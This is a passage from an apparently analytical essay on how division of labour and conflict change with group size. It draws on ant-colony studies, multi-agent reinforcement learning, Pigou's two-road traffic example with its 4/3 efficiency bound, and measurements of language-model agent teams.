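Some of the most direct evidence comes from ants. *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour* (Ulrich et al., 2018) tracked colonies of clonal raider ants that were genetically identical and the same age, so neither genes nor age could explain why they did different work. Division of labor appeared in colonies of only six ants. *The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants*, the researchers' own account of the study, reports that colonies ranged from 1 to 16 ants and that individual workers became more specialized as colony size increased.

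The researchers expected to need social interactions to explain this, but an older model without them reproduced the results. In that model, an ant starts a task when the need for it passes her threshold. The ant with the lowest threshold acts first, and her work keeps the need from reaching the others' thresholds. Small differences in thresholds can therefore lead to stable differences in work. Larger colonies keep conditions steadier, so chance has less influence on who does what.

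Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, tested the same species on a single task. They put a dead ant of another species into each colony of four or eight workers three times and recorded which workers tried to sting it. Workers in the larger colonies differed more from each other and behaved more consistently across trials. A larger group can look more varied just because it has more members, so the researchers also drew random sets of four ants from the colonies of eight. The 95% interval for average variation in these sets was 0.92 to 1.17, compared with an average of 0.82 in the real colonies of four.

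Other ants do not follow this pattern. *Larger colonies do not have more specialized workers* (Dornhaus, Holley and Franks, 2009) found that colony size affected neither individual specialization nor the overall division of labor in *Temnothorax albipennis*. Small colonies of this species relied more on their most active worker than large ones did. *Why do not all workers work?* (Dornhaus, Holley and colleagues) reports that one ant in a small colony carried 57% of everything the colony moved to its new nest, while larger colonies spread the carrying more evenly.

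When larger groups do specialize more, it may be because they are more stable. *Group size and labour demands determine division of labour* (Netz, Fawcett and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups that averaged 5, 10 or 33 members, with members joining and dying at random. Each individual chose tasks by weighing its own skill against the group's needs. Even when individuals ignored their skill and always chose the most neglected task, they changed tasks fewer than 1.5 times in an average lifetime, compared with about 17 times if they had chosen at random between two tasks.

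This happens because once the group has covered every task, nobody has a reason to switch tasks until a death or an arrival upsets the balance. One death removes a fifth of a group of five but only 3% of a group of 33, so members of large groups switch less often. Netz and colleagues also calculated how readily individuals should switch for the good of the group. This optimal readiness was generally higher in large groups, so a smaller benefit from switching does not explain why they specialized more.

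Adding tasks mostly had the opposite effect to adding individuals. When there were more tasks, individuals usually switched between them more often, because it was harder to keep the work evenly distributed. By contrast, cooks specialized more in the larger Overcooked kitchens. Making a task larger can therefore increase or decrease specialization, depending on what the designer adds.

### What limits the division of labor

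In human economies, specialization often grows with the market. Garicano and Hubbard (2009) find that lawyers in larger local markets are more likely to work in firms that specialize in one field. But Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the costs of coordinating specialists whose tasks depend on each other often limit specialization more than market size does.

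A simple formula shows how coordination costs could stop specialization from increasing. Suppose each worker in a team of n specialists produces √n units but spends the equivalent of 0.1n units on coordination. Net output per worker is then

√n − 0.1n,

which is highest at n = 25, where each worker produces 2.5 units. A single team of 100 would produce nothing after coordination costs, but four teams of 25 would still produce 2.5 units per worker. With these costs, a growing company should copy its teams instead of dividing the work further. If the coordination cost fell to 0.05n, the best team would have 100 members. In this example, cheaper coordination increases specialization, but a larger workforce does not.

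Learning agents also need a way to divide roles, whatever the size of their group. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) trained 960 simulated individuals living on separate islands. Individuals of the same species shared a policy network. When a species earned more reward on an island, the method sent more of its members there in later episodes.

In one game designed by Leibo and colleagues, two kinds of shrub suppress each other's growth. An animal's reward rises with each consecutive shrub of the same kind it eats, up to a limit, and drops back to 1 when it switches kinds. The researchers compared a single species with four species, keeping the total number of individuals the same. Both versions settled at the same island population size, but the four species earned more, in total and per individual.

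The difference in earnings therefore came from having several networks, not from having more animals on an island. Leibo and colleagues explain that a single network must represent both diets and decide which one each animal should follow. A larger network would help with representing the diets but not necessarily with choosing between them. This is a reason to doubt that larger models need more specialized agents, though the experiment did not vary the size of the networks.

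### Specialization without a benefit

Agents can specialize even when specializing does not make them better at their work. Dornhaus (2008), in *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, measured how quickly workers gathered honey, gathered protein, collected nest material and carried brood. Ants that specialized in a task were no more efficient at it. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, a study of wasps, found that specialization was harmful.

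Specialists can have a clear advantage when their bodies differ. *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation* gives the example of *Pheidole dentata*, an ant whose large workers win more fights than its small ones. But it found no gain in efficiency from specializing in carrying brood. *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* presents a model in which individuals forage when hungry and share what they find. This produces a division of labor, even though the model assumes that neither behavior evolved for that purpose.

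Ulrich and colleagues found that larger ant colonies had more division of labor and more offspring per ant. But in their model, the steadier conditions in larger colonies came mainly from colony size and less from division of labor. Specialization can increase without being the main reason a group does well. It can even increase while the group does worse, as it did with the specialist cooks who served less soup in larger kitchens. So a designer may be able to avoid some specialization with little loss of performance.

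### Do specialists want different things?

The second premise fails in several cases already described. Four robots with four different goals did as well as four robots with the same goal, because each could reach its goal without getting in another's way. The animals that eat shrubs even help each other by specializing. An animal that eats only the first kind of shrub clears space for the second kind, which gives other animals more to eat.

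Leibo and colleagues also tested a version in which the reward for eating one kind of shrub stopped rising at 8, while the reward for the other could reach 250. Both kinds of specialist still did better when the other was present, but every animal had a reason to prefer the role with the higher reward. They conflicted over who got which role, not over whether to divide the work. If they had shared their rewards equally, this conflict would have disappeared without any change in specialization.

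Agents can also conflict without specializing, as the identical robots in the corridor do. *Scaling of speed with group size in cooperative transport* notes that ant workers may interfere with each other when too many of them do one task. Assigning some of those ants to another task would make the colony more specialized and reduce the interference.

The third premise is true only in some places. The two robots that shared a charger disagreed about which way to move it only when it was between their best positions. At the best compromise, however, the agents' gradients cancel, however many agents there are, so some must conflict unless all are zero. Adding agents makes this conflict look weaker, which can be misleading.

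### Why average conflict shrinks in a large group

Suppose n agents have gradients g₁, …, gₙ, each of length 1, that add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is then also zero. Expanding it gives n terms of the form gᵢ · gᵢ, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) terms that compare different agents. If c is the average cosine between two different agents' gradients,

0 = n + n(n − 1)c, so c = −1/(n − 1).

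The value of c is −1 for two agents, −0.1 for eleven, and −0.01 for 101. No group of the same size can have a lower average, because the squared length of a sum can't be negative. Many agents cannot all strongly oppose one another, because two agents that oppose a third strongly enough must partly agree with each other.

A weaker average conflict does not necessarily reduce the loss from sharing. Suppose half of a group of robots do best with a shared charger at 0 and the other half with it at 1, and each robot's loss is half the squared distance between the charger and that robot's best position for it. The best compromise is to put the charger at 0.5, where each robot has a loss of 0.125.

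| Robots | Average cosine | Loss per robot | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.125 | 12.5 |

With a hundred robots, 2,500 pairs are completely opposed and 2,450 agree completely, so the average across all pairs is almost zero. A researcher who measured only this average might conclude that adding robots had removed the conflict, although each robot is as badly off as before. Comparing the average with its lowest possible value, −1/(n − 1) for n robots, would avoid this mistake.

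The loss per robot can rise as a group grows, but it need not rise without limit. Suppose that the robots' best positions are independent random draws with variance σ². At the best compromise, the expected loss per robot is

½σ²(1 − 1/n).

The loss per robot is 0.25σ² for two robots, 0.45σ² for ten and 0.495σ² for a hundred, and it never reaches 0.5σ². Most of the increase comes from the first few robots. After that, the loss rises much further only if the added robots have more varied needs than the existing ones. Giving each group of similar robots its own charger would reduce the loss but require more chargers.

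### Two roads and a bound on waste

When agents have separate rewards, they may not settle at the best compromise. In an example by the economist Arthur Pigou, drivers choose between two roads to the same place. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide one. At equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road and drives for an hour.

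If half the drivers took the wide road instead, they would still need an hour, but the others would need only 30 minutes. The average would fall to 45 minutes, so the equilibrium takes 4/3 as long as the best arrangement. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that this is the worst possible ratio for any road network in which delays rise linearly with traffic. This bound holds for any number of drivers, provided each is too small a part of the traffic to affect the delays noticeably.

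For the proof, let the delay on road e be aₑx + bₑ when its traffic is x, where aₑ and bₑ are nonnegative. Let fₑ be the traffic on that road at equilibrium, and gₑ the traffic in the best arrangement. Let E and B be the total travel times in these two cases.

At equilibrium, every driver is already on a quickest route. If the delays stayed fixed while drivers moved to the best arrangement, total travel time could not fall, so

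E ≤ Σ gₑ(aₑfₑ + bₑ) = B + Σ aₑgₑ(fₑ − gₑ).

The product gₑ(fₑ − gₑ) is largest when gₑ is half of fₑ, so it is at most fₑ²/4. The last sum is therefore at most (1/4)Σ aₑfₑ² ≤ E/4. So E ≤ B + E/4, which gives E ≤ (4/3)B.

This bound does not depend on the number of drivers. If individual drivers are large enough to affect delays, the bound for linear delays is higher, 5/2, but it does not depend on their number either. How steeply delays rise matters more. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x, the equilibrium takes about 3.5 times as long as the best arrangement.

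More traffic can even reduce the relative waste. If the number of drivers in Pigou's example grows tenfold but the roads stay the same, the narrow road fills until it takes an hour, and everyone else takes the wide road. Moving half of the narrow road's drivers to the wide road would still save time, but total travel time at equilibrium is now only 2.6% longer than in the best arrangement, because most drivers use the wide road in either case.

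The bound and the corridor game, where a hundred robots lost 96% of the best total, describe the same problem, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose n robots divide a set of trips equally, and each robot can make a trip through the corridor in X hours or around the building in one hour. Each trip through the corridor saves 1 − X hours, so a robot that makes xᵢ trips that way saves xᵢ(1 − X) hours, which is its reward in the corridor game.

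At equilibrium, the hundred robots lose 96% of the time they could save, but their total travel time is only 32% above the minimum. For ten robots, the figures are 67% and 22%, and for two they are 11% and 4%. Conflict can therefore seem to ruin a large system or only slow it down, depending on whether one measures the remaining benefit or the total travel time.

A designer can remove this waste by charging each driver for the delay they cause others. On the narrow road, the charge would equal x hours, so drivers would treat the trip as if it took 2x hours. They would then divide evenly between the roads. The difference rewards in the corridor work the same way, and both methods need someone who can measure the traffic and enforce the charge.

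### When crowding helps

Conflict from adding agents can also improve what they learn. In another game from Leibo and colleagues, agents are young clams that can swim until they settle, and then stay put and collect food. Settling immediately is a local optimum. Swimming to a distant patch of nutrients first would earn more, but a clam that swims a little farther without reaching a patch only loses feeding time.

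A clam learning alone never escaped this local optimum. With a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it can't predict, it found the patches only occasionally. When many clams started close together, those whose shells touched collected no food. This gave them a reason to swim outward, and some discovered the patches. The clams still swam to the patches when the researchers tested them alone.

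The best islands usually settled at about 32 clams. Groups with a fixed size of 32 could also learn the strategy, but less consistently, and their performance later fell back to that of the local optimum. Crowding therefore accounted for much of the benefit, while changing population sizes made it more reliable. The clams competed for space in a shared environment, but their conflict did not depend on having different roles.

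### Do larger models have less interference?

Extra parameters can remove a conflict in a shared network. An agent identifier, for example, gives each robot its own offsets. The robots' best behaviors differ as much as before, but they no longer require different values of the same parameters.

If a larger network can reproduce a smaller one, for example by setting the extra weights to zero, its best possible result is at least as good as the smaller network's. This makes it hard to argue that larger models must have more conflict. But the network may need to grow with the number of agents. If a hundred robots each need an unrelated output, the network must be able to store a hundred different answers.

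Research on translation supports the view that larger networks reduce conflict. In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2023), Shaham and colleagues reported that languages sharing a network interfered substantially mainly when the network was very small for the amount of training data. Standard networks with fewer than a billion parameters largely avoided the problem. This agrees with Xin and colleagues' finding that larger networks improved the whole trade-off curve between French and Chinese.

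The results for agents are less consistent. Christianos and colleagues widened a shared network in proportion to the number of agent types, but it still performed poorly, which suggests that training did not make good use of the extra capacity. Zeng and colleagues trained teams of language models and found that the advantage of separate policies over a shared one grew with model size in some workflows and shrank in others. Both results are about performance, so they don't directly show whether gradients conflict more or less in a larger model.

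The earlier results on team size don't settle the question either, because neither shows that a larger network makes the agents' needs harder to reconcile. HyperMARL outperformed a shared network at reaching different goals only with eight robots, and the exponential loss from using one policy depends on an unusually strict reward rule.

A larger model can't remove a conflict that lies outside its parameters. It can't widen a corridor or let one search function return both an error and an empty list for the same query. More capable robots with separate rewards might waste more of the corridor's capacity if they reach the wasteful equilibrium sooner than weaker robots, which are still learning to use the corridor.

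### What happens when language-model teams grow

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, covering six sets of tasks and using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. There were four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs. Centralized teams had an orchestrator that divided the work and checked it. In decentralized teams, agents debated with each other. Hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

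The effect of using a team varied widely. On financial analysis, centralized teams did 80.8% better than single agents, because different agents could study regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. On a planning task in Minecraft, independent teams did 70% worse. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

The planning task shows how a team can fail without conflict. A single agent could look up a recipe, put the materials in place and craft the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, though only the third job was necessary. The agents had the same goal, but they used part of a limited budget on messages and redundant work.

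Kim and colleagues measured several of these drawbacks separately. The table shows the average number of turns, the share of tasks completed, and the rate of coordination failures. These failures include misunderstood messages, clashes over who does what, and agents working from different versions of the situation.

| System | Turns | Tasks completed | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | – |
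| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0% | 0% |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 47.7% | 3.2% |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 46.3% | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% | 12.4% |

Coordination failures are the closest of these measures to conflict, but an agent can misunderstand a message without having a different objective. Independent agents had no such failures and still did worst. They had no way to correct each other, and the system combined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures but completed nearly as many tasks as single agents.

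Errors can also spread through a team whose members agree on the goal. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, but these figures are estimates of extra work, based on the agents' records, and don't measure how many more tasks failed. The completion rates in the table imply that independent teams failed 1.18 times as many tasks as single agents, while the other teams failed about as many as single agents did. In the statistical analysis, error amplification did not significantly predict performance once other factors were included.

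The number of agents was not a significant predictor on its own either. Kim and colleagues found that teams helped less when a single agent already performed well, with a threshold of about 45% of tasks completed. They call this their most robust finding, but the term that represents it, the interaction between single-agent performance and team size, was no longer significant in the stricter analysis that grouped results by task set. Decentralized teams also did 5.6% better than single agents on a set of office tasks where single agents already completed 63%.

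The paper predicts that the number of turns rises faster than the number of agents, from 7.2 for one agent to about 157 for ten. But this prediction is uncertain, because the main analysis covers only one to four agents and the kinds of team differ in more than size. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralized teams using the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

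All the systems had about the same total budget, so each agent in a larger team had less to work with. That makes the comparison fair for someone deciding how to spend a fixed budget, but it also builds one disadvantage of larger teams into the experiment. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) instead measures how much teams consume as they grow. On application-building tasks, consumption per agent fell until teams had about eight agents and then rose, while total consumption kept growing.

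Neither paper shows that more agents create more conflict between objectives. To test that, an experimenter would have to compare teams that have the same number of agents, messages and budget, and differ only in whether the agents' goals agree. Repeating the comparison with larger teams would show whether disagreement lowers the team's score more as teams grow. Without such a test, overhead and conflict can look the same, since both lower the score when agents are added.

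### Necessary, likely or avoidable at a cost

Conflict is an unavoidable result of growth only if it appears however the designer lets the system grow. Adding agents does not always create it. If a company copies its warehouse, giving the second building its own fleet, aisles and orders, it has twice as many robots but no new conflict. However, it has to build a second set of aisles, and the fleets learn less from each other if they have separate networks.

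Conflict becomes unavoidable when agents need more of something than there is. Suppose an aisle can carry 60 trips an hour, and each robot earns its highest reward by making 10. The aisle has room for only six such robots. If there are seven and each is rewarded only for its own trips, no training method can give them all their best outcome while the aisle and the rewards stay the same. A common reward would make the robots agree on how to divide the trips, but the aisle would still carry only 60 an hour.

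Conflict is likely when a designer adds agents with separate rewards without increasing the supply of a scarce resource. The designer can often reduce it by adding capacity, charging for use or changing the rewards, but each remedy has drawbacks. Someone must also be able to enforce charges or new rewards, which is harder when the agents have different owners.

Enlarging the task does not make conflict necessary either, and the evidence doesn't show that it generally makes conflict likely. More floor space can relieve a crowded aisle. More kinds of work can increase the demands on a shared network or workstation, but they can also make it easier for agents to stay out of each other's way. The cooks in larger kitchens did worse even though they shared every reward, so their results are evidence of a learning problem, not of opposed goals.

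The evidence suggests that larger models don't inevitably create conflict. Extra parameters can let agents share a network without compromising, although this takes more memory and computation, and training may still fail to find the right solution. But if agents compete for a fixed number of trips or need incompatible features in one program, someone has to change the resource, the requirements or the rewards, whatever the model's size.
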